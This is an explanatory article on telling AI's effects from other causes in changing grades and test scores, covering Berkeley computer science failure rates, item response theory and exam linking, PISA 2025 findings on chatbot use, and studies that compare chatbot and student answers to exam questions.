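# Telling the effects of AI from other causes when grades, jobs and incident counts change

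## What it means to say that AI moved an average

Causal attribution means working out how much of a change in a measured quantity comes from one cause. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people have credited or blamed AI for changes in many averages and counts, including exam results, the hiring of young workers and the number of reported software flaws. Causes unrelated to AI also change all of these, and some of those causes began in the same years. A change after 2022 is therefore poor evidence by itself that AI was the cause.

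In spring 2026, an unusually large share of students failed each of two introductory computer science courses at the University of California, Berkeley. Litong Deng reported the figures in the student newspaper, the *Daily Californian*, using data from Berkeleytime, a website that shows the university's grade distributions. In CS 10, a first course for people who have never programmed, 35.3% of students got an F. In CS 61A, the faster course that begins the main computer science sequence, 10.6% did. Neither course had a share above 10% in spring 2024 or spring 2025. The department's guideline is that 7% of students in such courses should get a D or an F, so the share of Fs alone in CS 10 was about five times the guideline for Ds and Fs combined. Instructors gave Deng three possible reasons: students rely more on AI, they arrive with weaker mathematics, and the courses have too few staff.

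### Observed value and counterfactual

To say that AI raised the failure rate is to compare two numbers. One is the rate that Berkeley recorded. The other is the counterfactual, meaning what the metric would have been over the same period without AI. The effect is the difference:

effect of AI = observed metric − counterfactual metric

The observed failure rate in CS 10 is 35.3%, but nobody can observe what it would have been without AI. Last year's rate is not a reliable substitute, because that class had different students, different exam questions and perhaps more teaching assistants. Using it would attribute at least 25.3 percentage points to AI. Students also already had ChatGPT, which was more than a year old in spring 2024, so neither of the earlier springs shows the failure rate without AI. If that rate would have been 20% in 2026, AI added 15.3 points, but if it would have been 40%,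 AI lowered the rate by 4.7 points, even though failures more than tripled that year. The recorded grades are compatible with both, so any argument about AI's effect on them depends on what the failure rate would have been without it.

### Confounders, mediators and composition effects

A confounder is a cause other than AI that changes the metric and either correlates with AI use or coincides with AI's arrival. Staffing is a likely confounder at Berkeley. The UCLA Faculty Association's *straws in wind part 323* (2026) quotes a *Daily Californian* article in which the department's chair, Jelani Nelson, attributes the shortage of teaching assistants to their cost. An undergraduate assistant now costs the department between $71.95 and $80.51 an hour, largely because assistants won partial tuition waivers in a grievance in January 2020, and the campus responded by hiring fewer of them. The cuts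 had nothing to do with chatbots, but they reached students in the same years, and a student who cannot get a turn at office hours has one more reason to ask ChatGPT. Someone who compared heavy AI users with light ones, or 2026 with 2020, without accounting for staffing would count some of the damage from thin staffing as damage from AI.

A mediator is a step through which AI affects the metric. Suppose a student has a chatbot write the weekly lab exercises, practises less as a result, and then does badly in the exam. The mediator here is practice, and an analyst who controls for it by comparing only students who practised equally removes part of the effect they are trying to measure, because using the chatbot hurt the exam result by reducing practice.

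A composition effect is a change in an average that comes from a change in who is being averaged. Berkeley cut its admissions targets for computer science majors from fall 2022, for reasons that had little to do with AI or the job market, according to Nelson in *At Berkeley, the enrollment dip*. If fewer of the students in introductory courses are now committed programmers, the failure rate can rise even though each group of students does as well as before. One can check for this by splitting the failure rate by group. The timing doesn't fit this explanation well, though, because the cuts began in 2022 and the failure rate was still at or below 10% in spring 2025.

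The decline in students' mathematics is well documented but harder to attribute to a cause. Nearly one in five University of California freshmen fail introductory mathematics, double the share in 2020–21 (The College Fix, *Nearly 1 in 5 U. California freshmen are failing introductory math*, 2026). Santa Barbara has the lowest failure rate of the campuses (Bendell, *UC students are increasingly failing introductory math courses*, 2026). At UCLA, regents' data show that grades in these classes have dropped over five years (Daily Bruin, *Grades in introductory math classes are declining across the UC, data shows*, 2026). AI could also have affected these course grades, so placement is better evidence of what students knew when they arrived. At UC San Diego, the number of students placed in the lowest mathematics courses rose from 490 to 916 in 2024 (Burke, *Amid rise in first-year students unprepared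 for college math*, 2026).

If pandemic schooling left students less prepared in mathematics, for example, then weak preparation is a confounder, and a fair estimate of AI's effect has to adjust for it. But a typical freshman of fall 2025 was in tenth grade when ChatGPT appeared. If a chatbot did some of that student's algebra homework, then weak preparation is partly a mediator, and adjusting for it also removes some of AI's effect. Whether to adjust depends on whether "without AI" means no AI in this course or no AI since 2022, and an attribution claim that doesn't specify which has no definite size.

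It is also unclear how far weak math skills could explain the Fs. According to the fall 2025 *Syllabus & Course Policies* for CS 61A, the course never requires calculus but regularly uses arithmetic and algebra.

### Why the shares need not add up to 100%

When a change has several possible causes, it often can't be divided into separate amounts due to AI, preparation and staffing. This is because causes can interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether another is present. In this invented example with two causes, the cells show the share of students who fail.

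| | Does the labs unaided | Relies on AI for the labs |
|---|---|---|
| Well prepared | 5% | 8% |
| Weakly prepared | 8% | 30% |

A possible explanation for these numbers is that well-prepared students who rely on a chatbot can still solve exam problems, while weakly prepared students catch up by the end of term if they work through the labs themselves but not if they have the chatbot do them.

Suppose a whole class moves from the top left to the bottom right. Failures rise by 25 points, from 5% to 30%. Weak preparation alone would have added 3 points, and so would AI reliance alone. The other 19 points appear only when both are present. If we take AI away from the final class, failures fall by 22 points to 8%, so AI accounts for 88% of the rise. If we restore good preparation and leave AI in place, failures also fall to 8%, so weak preparation accounts for 88% as well, and the two shares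 add up to 176%. If we instead add each cause by itself to the original class, each accounts for 12% of the rise, and together they account for 24%.

Each calculation is correct, but they make different comparisons. The counterfactual defined above removes AI and leaves everything else about the period as it was, including weak preparation, so it gives 22 points. The remaining 3 points are not the whole contribution of weak preparation.

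The shares can also add up to less than the whole increase. If either cause were enough on its own to push failures to 30%, removing AI alone would change nothing, and neither would removing weak preparation alone. Both shares would be zero, even though failures had gone up for those two reasons. Evidence for one of the Berkeley instructors' three explanations therefore does not count against the others.

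### Whether it moved, whether AI moved it, and how

People often confuse three questions: whether the metric really changed, whether AI changed it, and how AI did so. A confident answer to one is little help in answering the others.

The share of Fs in CS 61A may have barely moved, since a rise from "no more than 10%" to 10.6% could be as small as 0.6 points. The jump in CS 10 is large, but the course may be small. It had two lab sections in fall 2025 and one in spring 2026, and in a class of 50, for example, five more Fs would add ten points. CS 10 also drew attention because its figure was extreme, which is another reason for caution.

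A change in grading rules can also move an average. CS10's *Syllabus* for spring 2024 counted labs for 6% of the grade, and CS10's *Syllabus* for spring 2026 counted them for 20%. In both, a total below 60% of the points was an F. A student with 30% on the labs and 65% on everything else would have received 0.06 × 30 + 0.94 × 65 = 62.9% in 2024, a D, and 0.20 × 30 + 0.80 × 65 = 58% in 2026, an F for the same work. CS10's *Syllabus* for fall 2025 already used the new weights, so comparing that term with spring 2026 would avoid this problem. The same professor taught the course in all three terms, so a stricter new instructor is unlikely to explain a drop in grades.

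CS 61A's cutoff for an F looks steadier. It was 160 points out of 300 in the summer 2024 *Syllabus & Course Policies*, and it was the same in fall 2025. Because the course has no curve, the failure rate can rise either when students know less or when the exam is harder.

If AI helped change the rate, it could have done so in at least three ways, not all of which lead to more Fs.

Because AI can do the coursework, it should make failures rarer, and in CS 10 it should have made them very rare. Labs, projects and attendance were worth 250 of the 400 points in spring 2026, and a student needed 240 to avoid an F. A student who attended and submitted perfect labs and projects, even if AI wrote them, had a D before earning any exam points. The exams were take-home and open-note, with a 48-hour window and two optional retakes. The rules forbade getting answers from AI, but the format did little to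 prevent it.

AI can also reduce learning, which shows when students have to work alone. CS 61A held its fall 2025 exams in person and on paper. Coursework was worth 140 points, so a student with perfect coursework needed only 20 of the 160 exam points to avoid an F. Lost learning could easily turn a B into a C, but it would have to be almost total to produce an F, unless the student was also missing coursework. Spring 2026 had a different set of exams, so this calculation may not carry over exactly, but it suggests that a jump in Fs has more to do with missing work or penalties than with students who did all the work and learned little. Any of the instructors' three causes could explain the missing work.

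The last way AI can move an average is through the institution's response to it. Any cheating on a CS 10 exam brings an immediate F, which looks the same in a table of grades as an F for low marks. That penalty already existed in spring 2024, and by fall 2025 the course had also made it misconduct to obtain answers from generative AI. Midway through spring 2026, CS 61A staff announced on the course home page that the two remaining projects would have oral exams (CS 61A, 2026). The announcement gives no reason, but oral exams make it harder for students to get marks for code they cannot explain.

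The following term, CS 61A's instructors responded explicitly to AI by rewriting the fall *Syllabus* (2026) for "the AI era". Under the new syllabus, software logs how students produce their assignments, and an AI tutor questions them about their homework code. Most weeks, students also take a ten-minute quiz in person on a variant of a homework problem. Homework fell from 20 points to 10, and those 10 points moved to the quizzes. The cutoff for an F stayed at 160 points.

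Failures that come from such changes count as effects of AI under the definition above, because nobody would have made the changes without AI. But they are not evidence that students learned less. A dean deciding whether to restrict chatbots needs to know how AI affected the number of Fs, and the total effect does not show that.

### The same cause can raise one mark and lower another

AI can raise an average by some routes and lower it by others, so its effect depends on what goes into the average. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a June 2026 preprint by Rismanchian and colleagues on students who used ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. After ChatGPT's release, students did worse on word problems in supervised exams but got more of them right in unsupervised work. Word problems are easy to paste into a chatbot. The researchers could not see what else was on the students' screens,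 so they had to infer AI use, but a general decline in ability would hardly explain why results on the same kind of problem moved in opposite directions.

A course grade combines unsupervised and supervised work. Suppose AI adds 8 points to unsupervised marks and takes 8 points off supervised ones, and let *w* be the weight of unsupervised work in the final grade. The average then changes by 8*w* − 8(1 − *w*) = 16*w* − 8 points. If three quarters of the grade is unsupervised, the average rises by 4 points, and if one quarter is, it falls by 4. If half is, the average stays the same, even though AI has changed every mark that went into it. AI can therefore raise grades in one department and failures in another. This could also explain why top marks rose most where students write at home, which Berkeley researcher Igor Chirikov found in Texas data reported in Times Higher Education's *Grade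 inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* (2026).

### Exposure and adoption

Chirikov judged courses by their syllabi, without seeing what any student did with a chatbot, so the study measures exposure and not adoption.

AI exposure is an estimate of how much of the work in a job or course AI could do or is used for, whether or not a given person or firm uses it. CS 10 has projects and take-home exams, so its exposure is high even for a student who has never used a chatbot.

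AI adoption is observed or reported use of AI by a particular person or organisation. A student's answer to a survey about chatbot use measures adoption, as does a company's record of its paid AI subscriptions.

Adoption measures actual use of AI, but comparing adopters with non-adopters can mislead because people choose whether to adopt. If the students who turn to a chatbot are mostly those who were already failing, adopters will have worse grades even if the chatbot did them no harm. Measuring a course's exposure to AI instead removes some of that problem, because students have less control over it. However, exposure doesn't distinguish between students in the same course who used AI for every lab and those who did all the labs themselves.

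## Separating the difficulty of an exam from the ability of its takers

Like CS 61A's failure rate, the mean score on an exam depends on both the students and the questions. If the average falls from 70% to 62%, the students may know less, the lecturer may have set harder questions, or both may be true. Finding out whether AI has reduced learning requires separating any change in the students from any change in the questions.

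Testing organisations separate an exam's difficulty from its takers' ability with item response theory, a family of statistical models that predict each student's answer to each question (an "item") instead of working with total scores.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The simplest of these is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each student one number, ability, and each question one number, difficulty. The gap between the two sets the chance of a correct answer:

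P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability that the student answers correctly, θ (theta) is the student's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. P is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and 27% when it is one unit lower.

The two-parameter logistic model adds a third number, *a*, for how sharply the question separates stronger students from weaker ones. This is the question's discrimination:

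P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A student one unit above the difficulty gets the question right 88% of the time when *a* = 2, but only 62% of the time when *a* = 0.5. A confusingly worded question tends to have a low *a*, because strong students misread it nearly as often as weak ones do. The Rasch model is the special case in which *a* is 1 for every question.

"Ability" here is a technical term for whatever makes a student more likely to answer this kind of question correctly on the day, including teaching, practice and effort, so higher ability does not necessarily mean more talent.

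### Why the answers to one exam cannot fix the scale

For any constant c,

a((θ + c) − (b + c)) = a(θ − b)

so adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves every probability unchanged. Psychometricians call this scale indeterminacy. An exam produces only right and wrong answers, and since their probabilities are the same for every c, no number of students is enough to find out which c is correct. In the two-parameter model the size of the unit is arbitrary too, because one can double every θ and b and halve every *a* with the same result.

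Software resolves this by convention, usually by setting the average ability of the class to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. That is harmless within one exam, but separate analyses of the 2022 and 2026 exams would both give an average ability of 0. Even if the 2026 class had learned half as much, the whole change would appear in the estimated difficulty of the questions.

Suppose a = 1 and a student of average ability has a 50% chance on a typical question, so that θ and b are both 0. The next year, the average student gets 62% on a new set of questions. A gap of 0.5 between ability and difficulty gives P = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) = 62%. The new questions could therefore be 0.5 easier and the students no better, or the students could be 0.5 more able and the questions just as hard. The result would also be 62% if ability fell by 1 and difficulty fell by 1.5, so a class could get higher marks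 even if chatbots had made it much weaker.

Suppose some questions appeared in both years, and the average student went from 50% to 56% on these anchor items. Because the difficulty of these questions has not changed, the students' ability must have risen. Solving the formula for the gap gives ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24, which is the rise in ability. The same calculation for the new questions gives ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49. The remaining 0.25 is the fall in difficulty, so higher ability and easier questions each account for about half of the change.

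These percentages are for a student of average ability. A class's mean score moves a little less, because the curve is flatter for students far from the middle. If abilities have a standard deviation of 1, a rise of 0.5 moves the class mean from 50% to about 60%. Analysts therefore fit the model to all the individual answers instead of converting class averages.

### Linking two exams with anchor items

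The first step is to choose anchors that form a small version of the whole exam, with the same mix of topics and difficulty. If all the anchors were algebra, a class that had improved only in algebra would seem to have improved at everything. A common rule of thumb is that anchors should make up at least a fifth of the exam. They need the same wording both times, and roughly the same position, since tired students do worse near the end. Students must also not have seen them before, which is harder to ensure when anyone who remembers a question can get a worked answer from a chatbot.

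The analyst then fits the model to each year's answers separately. Each fit puts its own class's average ability at 0, so every anchor ends up with two difficulty estimates, one on each year's scale. The questions themselves are identical, so a general shift between the two sets of estimates comes from the different zeros. These invented figures continue the example above:

| Anchor | Year 1 difficulty | Year 2 difficulty | Year 2 difficulty if E has leaked |
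|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.00 | −1.24 | −1.24 |
| B | −0.40 | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| C | 0.00 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| E | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.24 |
| Mean | 0.00 | −0.24 | −0.44 |
| Standard deviation | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.47 |

Mean/sigma linking converts the second year's numbers to the first year's scale with a straight line:

θ on the year 1 scale = A × (θ on the year 2 scale) + B

Difficulties convert in the same way, and discriminations are divided by A. The slope A is the standard deviation of the anchors' difficulties in year 1 divided by that in year 2. The constant B is the mean of the anchors' difficulties in year 1 minus A times their mean in year 2. If no question has leaked, A is 1 and B is 0.24. The average student of year 2, who is at 0 on that year's scale, is therefore at 0.24 on the year 1 scale. The new questions' difficulty of −0.49 on the year 2 scale converts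 to −0.25.

Stocking–Lord linking, named after the psychometricians Martha Stocking and Frederic Lord, compares whole curves instead of means and standard deviations. For a student of a given ability, the probabilities of answering each anchor correctly add up to the number of anchors the student is expected to get right. Let T₁(θ) be that number according to the year 1 estimates, and T₂(θ) the same number according to the year 2 estimates after conversion with some A and B. The method chooses the A and B that minimise the sum of (T₁(θ) − T₂(θ))² over a range of abilities. It takes discrimination into account. It is also less sensitive than mean/sigma linking to a bad difficulty estimate for a question so hard that almost nobody gets it right, because the error barely changes the expected score, whereas mean/sigma linking counts it in full.

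The last step is to look for anchors that have drifted, meaning that their difficulty actually changed between the exams. In the last column of the table, question E has leaked and become one unit easier. Mean/sigma linking now gives A = 1.44 and B = 0.63, so one leaked question out of five has raised the estimated gain from 0.24 to 0.63. An analyst can spot E by plotting the two sets of difficulties against each other, because it lies far from the line through the other four questions. Dropping E and linking again brings B back to 0.24.

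This check only works if most of the anchors have kept their difficulty. If all five had leaked and become one unit easier, they would still lie on a straight line, and the analyst would report a gain in ability of 1.24. That is scale indeterminacy again. The analyst can only see that one anchor has moved relative to the others. (A question can also become easier for one group of students than for another of equal ability, which is called differential item functioning.)

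### Giving both exams to equivalent groups

Another method, which works even if the exams share no questions, is to assign each student at random to one exam or the other. The two groups then differ in ability only by chance, so the gap between their results measures the gap in difficulty. Suppose half of this year's class sits last year's exam and the other half sits the new one. If the average student gets 56% on the old exam and 62% on the new one, the new exam is easier by 0.25 logits. Last year's average student got 50% on the old exam, so this year's class is more able by 0.24 logits.

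Chance matters a lot in small classes. With 100 students in each half and a standard deviation of 15 points in individual scores, the standard error of the difference is 15 × √(2/100) = 2.1 points. A gap of 6 points would have a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 10.

Linking with anchors works however much the two classes differ, as long as the anchors' difficulty doesn't change. Linking with random groups works even if the two exams share no questions, but the allocation has to be random, the groups large, and the old exam as unfamiliar to students as the new one.

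Few university courses meet either set of conditions. Lecturers usually write a new exam each term and past papers circulate, so there are no secret questions to repeat. Everyone in a class normally sits the same exam, because students would object if a random draw gave some of them a harder one. In CS 10's take-home exams, an anchor question would have stopped being secret the first time it appeared. The Berkeley figures Deng reported are letter grades, with no record of who answered which question, so nobody can use them to tell a harder exam from a weaker class.

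### How PISA links its rounds

Large testing programmes plan for comparisons over time from the start. The best known is the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), in which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. The 2025 round tested 760,000 students in 91 countries, according to the Reuters report *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (Thomas, 2026). Each round covers one of the three subjects in detail, which in 2025 was science (OECD, *What is PISA?*).

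PISA calls its anchors trend items. The OECD compares two rounds only if they share enough of these questions and the questions have kept their measurement properties, which in the models above means their difficulty and discrimination. The students in both rounds must also be similarly representative of 15-year-olds in school. Within a round, PISA also uses random groups, by assigning different test booklets to students at random.

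The trend items are only some of the questions that PISA could have repeated, and a different selection would have given a slightly different conversion between the scales. The uncertainty this creates is called link error. Changes in method add to link error. In 2015, PISA made computers the main form of testing, adopted a more flexible statistical model, and stopped counting unanswered questions at the end of the test as wrong. The OECD includes the extra uncertainty from these changes in the link error and did not recalculate the older results with the new methods.

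To estimate the size of this error, the OECD has since 2015 compared countries' original results with results for the same students on the newer scaling, and measured how much the differences vary between countries. For reading between 2000 and 2018 it came to 4.04 points, according to the OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019). It enters the standard error of a change alongside the sampling errors of the two rounds:

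standard error of change = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + link error²)

If a country's average has a sampling error of 2.5 points in each round, the standard error of the change is 3.5 points without link error, and a change of 7 points is statistically significant. A link error of 4.04 points raises the standard error to 5.4, so the change has to exceed 10.5 points to be significant. Testing more students would reduce the sampling errors but not the link error.

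This probably explains why the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* found that the average science score across 35 countries was 3 points lower than in 2022, but not significantly so in statistical terms. An average over that many countries has very little sampling error, so most of the uncertainty must come from somewhere else. The falls of 9 points in mathematics and 14 in reading were significant. For comparison, students of about 15 typically gain 20 points in a year.

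Linking does not correct for everything that differs between rounds. Scotland held its 2025 test in September and October, earlier in the school year than before, according to the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*. The OECD estimates, with a wide margin of error, that a year of schooling and age adds 33.6 points to a Scottish student's reading score. At that rate, testing a month earlier would lower the average by about 3 points, and this would appear as a fall in ability even on a well-linked scale.

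### AI use and scores in PISA 2025

The 2025 round of PISA was the first to ask students how often they used AI chatbots for schoolwork. It asked about summarising a text, doing preliminary research, drafting an assignment and, more generally, using AI "to help me learn". The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that, on average across OECD countries, 46% of students used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Only 14% never or almost never used them for any of the four purposes, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*.

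That chapter compares science scores by how often students used AI. Students who did not use it for summarising, research or drafting tended to score higher than those who did. For learning in general, weekly users scored about the same as non-users once the OECD had adjusted for family background, while daily users and those who used it twice a month or less scored lower.

Publicity and press coverage simplified this. The video description for the OECD's *PISA findings on artificial intelligence use, reading skills and learning* (2026) states that higher-performing students "tend to be those who do not use artificial intelligence", without cautioning that the link may not be causal. Hong's *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (2026), which covered the results for *Fortune*, also carries the title "AI is hurting student test scores" on its web page. *New PISA report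 reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026), from the teachers' federation Education International, listed excessive use of AI among the causes of the decline.

According to the OECD, non-users tend to come from poorer families and frequent users from richer ones. Poorer students usually score lower, so family background cannot explain why non-users did better. This favours a causal reading.

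The pattern among users fits an effect of AI use much less well. For summarising and research, students who used a chatbot no more than twice a year scored lower than both non-users and students who used one between once a month and twice a week. Such rare use can hardly damage a student's grasp of science. If AI use were causing the gap, the rare users should have scored close to the non-users, with the moderate users further behind. The rare users more likely differed from the other students to begin with.

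As in any comparison of adopters with non-adopters, the users may also have been weaker to begin with, and PISA tests each student only once, so there is no earlier score to check. The bias can also run the other way, because motivation to learn was generally highest among weekly users, and one would normally expect motivated students to outscore others. Weekly users only matched non-users, which could mean that AI made no difference to them or that it took away a lead they would otherwise have had.

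Suppose students who used AI chatbots scored 10 points lower in science than non-users (an invented figure), and AI caused the entire gap. These chatbots reached the public only in late 2022, and by 2025 about 86% of students used them for schoolwork, so AI would have lowered the average science score by about 8.6 points. The measured fall was 3 points, so something else would have had to raise science scores by 5 or 6 points during three years in which reading and mathematics scores fell.

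Comparisons between countries don't clearly link larger falls in scores to heavier AI use either. Reading fell by 13 points in Japan and 12 in Estonia, where students use AI for schoolwork relatively little, and by 15 in Korea and 8 in Singapore, whose governments have pushed digital learning much harder. This is weak evidence, because it covers only four countries and they differ in many other ways.

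The OECD says the scores may reflect "a complex mix of who adopts AI and how they use it". PISA 2025 therefore doesn't support the claim that AI lowered scores, but it doesn't show that AI was harmless either.

### From a fall in ability to its cause

The fall in reading looks real. The OECD checked for measurement problems and concluded that they were unlikely to explain it, and changes in who sat the test did not explain the overall decline either. But reading scores peaked in 2012, a decade before ChatGPT. Thomas gives the average as 501 that year and 466 in 2025, a loss of 35 points. If 14 of those points were lost after 2022, about 21 were lost before then, although the two figures cover slightly different sets of countries. The decline sped up after 2022, from about 2 points a year to nearly 5. AI could have contributed to that, but so could other changes since 2022.

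Other explanations also have gaps. In the title of its report, Reuters blames a surge in screen time, but students' total time on digital devices fell slightly between 2022 and 2025, according to the OECD, even though more of them spent over an hour a day on social networks. Pandemic school closures don't match the falls in any simple way either. Sweden kept its schools open in spring 2020 and lost about 21 points in reading between 2022 and 2025, while Costa Rica closed its schools for around 20 weeks and had no significant change.

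Effort is harder to rule out, because the models include it in their measure of ability. In most countries, students reported trying less hard on the 2025 test than students reported in 2022. The OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* looked for signs of fatigue by comparing students randomly assigned to take reading in the first or second hour. Second-hour scores were more than 10 points lower on average, but they had been in earlier rounds too, and the fall since 2018 was more often than not steeper among students who took reading first. Declining stamina therefore probably isn't the reason. That comparison would not detect students who cared less from the start, though another OECD check found that slightly fewer students than before gave the same answer to contradictory statements.

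Good linking can establish that students in 2025 were worse at answering the same kind of reading questions than students in 2022. Scores would show the same 14-point fall whether the 2025 students had used chatbots to do their reading, spent the time on social media instead, or stopped trying on a test that doesn't count towards their grades.

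## When AI helps on some questions more than on others

Anchor items can put two exams on one scale only if the items are equally difficult on both. When students can use AI during an exam, a repeated question becomes easier for anyone who asks a chatbot. Suppose average students used to answer an anchor item correctly 50% of the time. This year, a fifth of them copy from a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, and the rest still score 50%. The success rate is now 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 50% = 59%. In the logistic model, this looks like a rise in ability of ln(0.59/0.41) = 0.36, even though the students' ability hasn't changed.

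AI does not make every anchor easier by the same amount. With the same copying, an anchor that average students used to get right 27% of the time would seem 0.62 easier, and one they used to get right 73% of the time would seem 0.24 easier. Chatbots also answer some questions less accurately than others. If the chatbot is right 20% of the time on an anchor that students get right 50% of the time, copying lowers the success rate to 44%, and the question seems 0.24 harder. These differences make anchors unreliable, but they also give analysts a way to look for AI use.

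### Differential item functioning

A question has differential item functioning (DIF) when two people of the same ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. With X = 1 for a correct answer and G for the group, this means that for at least some abilities θ

P(X = 1 | θ, G = 0) ≠ P(X = 1 | θ, G = 1)

If one group does worse on every question because it has learned less, that is a difference in ability, not differential item functioning (DIF). Test developers mostly use DIF to find unfair questions, such as a mathematics problem whose long wording trips up people who know the mathematics but are still learning the language.

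One common test for DIF is a logistic regression for each question:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

R is the rest score, the number of other questions the person got right, which stands in for ability. The analyst first fits the model with R alone, then adds G, then adds the product of R and G. If adding G improves the fit by more than chance would, the question is easier for one group than for equally able people in the other. If adding the product improves it further, the size of that gap depends on ability. In the older Mantel–Haenszel test, the analyst sorts people into bands with similar rest scores, compares the two groups' odds of a correct answer within each band, and pools the results into one odds ratio, which is 1 if there is no DIF.

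G can also represent when or how students took the exam instead of a demographic group. If G is 0 for students who took the exam before chatbots existed and 1 for those who took it afterwards, the test finds questions whose difficulty has changed relative to the others. G can also separate supervised from unsupervised sittings in the same year. If the school assigns students to the sittings at random, changes in teaching or intake cannot explain the result.

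Neither test can detect a rise shared by all the questions, because it raises the rest scores too. If AI helps on nearly every question, the few it doesn't help with will seem to have become harder. A uniform rise is weak evidence of AI use anyway, since better teaching, more effort or an easier exam could also produce it.

An uneven shift is better evidence because one can predict its shape in advance. If a share *s* of students, drawn from across the ability range, copy a chatbot's answers, the success rate on each question changes by

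*s* × (chatbot's success rate − students' unaided success rate)

Other causes, such as a teacher dropping a topic or a question leaking, also affect some questions more than others. But there is no particular reason to expect them to raise scores on the questions chatbots get right and lower scores on the ones they get wrong. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) relies on a similar contrast between word problems and graph problems on ALEKS.

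### Where chatbots and students diverge

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, compared two groups, students and chatbots. They used a 22-question chemistry test taken by 931 high school students and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam taken by over 4,800 people. They gave each test as a PDF to six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro (Google), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet (Anthropic). Each chatbot answered each test 20 times in separate sessions, making 120 artificial test-takers per test. The researchers then removed students whose ability fell outside the chatbots' range.

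Logistic regression flagged 10 questions on each test. In chemistry, the average success rate was 71% for students and 76% for chatbots, but on single questions the two groups were up to 50 points apart. The table shows the eight flagged questions that two chemistry experts discussed. The last column applies the formula above to a class in which a fifth of the students copy the chatbots' answers.

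| Question | Students | Chatbots | Subject | Change if a fifth copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 48% | 98% | Conservation of matter | +10 points |
| 16 | 43% | 92% | Concentration after several changes to a solution | +10 |
| 19 | 37% | 80% | Oxidation and reduction | +9 |
| 12 | 56% | 87% | What happens to salt when it dissolves | +6 |
| 7 | 97% | 67% | Particle diagrams of solutions | −6 |
| 14 | 83% | 46% | From gas volume to mass in several steps | −7 |
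| 15 | 78% | 37% | Gas volumes "measured under the same conditions" | −8 |
| 6 | 92% | 48% | Particle diagrams of solutions | −9 |

The class's average would rise by only 1 point, which nobody would notice.

The experts concluded that chatbots do well where fixed rules apply and badly with diagrams, implied meanings and long calculations. This is a hypothesis at best, because the experts knew which group each question favoured before they looked for reasons and did not examine unflagged questions for comparison. The chatbots also did well on question 16, even though it too takes several steps.

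To check for false alarms, the researchers ran a placebo test in which they replaced the chatbots with a random sample of students, so that any flagged question was a mistake. They repeated it 50 times for each exam. Logistic regression flagged no questions on the entrance exam, but it flagged chemistry questions 5, 9 and 10 in 8 to 11 runs each. Scores on these questions barely correlated with scores on the rest of the test, so the rest score was a poor guide to who would get them right. The researchers therefore recommend using the method only on questions where that correlation is at least 0.20. This excludes question 5, which was one of the ten flagged in the real comparison.

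They were harsher on Mantel–Haenszel, which flagged 46 of the 62 questions, and called it noisy. But its false alarm rate in the placebo test was about 3%, no higher than expected from a test at the 5% level. Mantel–Haenszel and logistic regression also gave opposite directions for all 20 questions that both flagged, which noise is unlikely to cause. A sign error in the Mantel–Haenszel results is more likely, since the raw success rates in chemistry agree with the logistic regression.

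The study shows what copying would look like if students handed a whole test to a chatbot and kept every answer. It has no data on whether any student used AI, so it does not measure cheating. Real users choose which questions to ask about and can overrule the reply. Since 97% of students got question 7 right by themselves, many would notice a chatbot's mistake there. Correcting such mistakes would leave only the gains in the pattern, and these are harder to distinguish from learning. The pattern will also change as chatbots improve.

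### A language model as a constant test-taker

Researchers have also used a chatbot to measure how hard an exam is. If the same version of a chatbot takes exams from different years, a change in its score must come from the exams. In *Artificial test-takers as transformed controls*, Suresh and Rawat (2026) applied this idea to the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test. They collected questions from 2007 to 2023 and compared exams from 2012 onwards, for which they had 1,204 questions. For each year, they drew 50 mock exams from that year's questions and gave them to one fixed version of GPT-4, which had to answer without writing out its reasoning. They interpreted the rise in its score as a fall in difficulty and subtracted it from the change in students' scores.

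The paper's abstract reports that difficulty fell by 0.21 standard deviations and adjusted student performance fell by 34 points, on a scale from 200 to 800, but neither figure is the change between 2012 and 2023. The 0.21 is a 12-year average of GPT-4's lead over the average student of 2012, which reached 0.6 standard deviations in 2023. In the table of main results, GPT-4 gained 59.8 points by 2023 and students lost 35. Adding the two gives an adjusted fall of 94.8 points. An adjusted fall of 34 would be slightly smaller than the unadjusted fall of 35, as if the exam had not become easier.

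An earlier preprint, *GPT takes the SAT* (Suresh and Rawat, 2024), reported a fall of 107 points since 2008, 71 from easier questions and 36 from lower student scores. Counted from 2012, its yearly estimates give the same 94.8-point fall for 2023. Those estimates average about 34 points over the 12 years, which is probably the source of the later abstract's figure. Starting one year earlier, in 2011, would reduce the 2023 fall by 26 points, to 69, because GPT-4 got 56% of the 2011 questions right but only 49% of the 2012 ones. The published standard error is 4.7 points, but it mostly reflects variation from redrawing mock exams from the same questions.

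The subtraction may also correct for difficulty twice, because the College Board, which runs the SAT, already adjusts students' scores for the difficulty of each exam. According to the preprint, GPT-4's scores came from one fixed conversion table for each of the SAT's two formats, so they include no yearly adjustment. If the College Board's adjustment worked, easier questions did not raise students' scores, and the fall was the unadjusted 35 points. The 94.8 figure is right only if that adjustment corrected for none of the change in difficulty.

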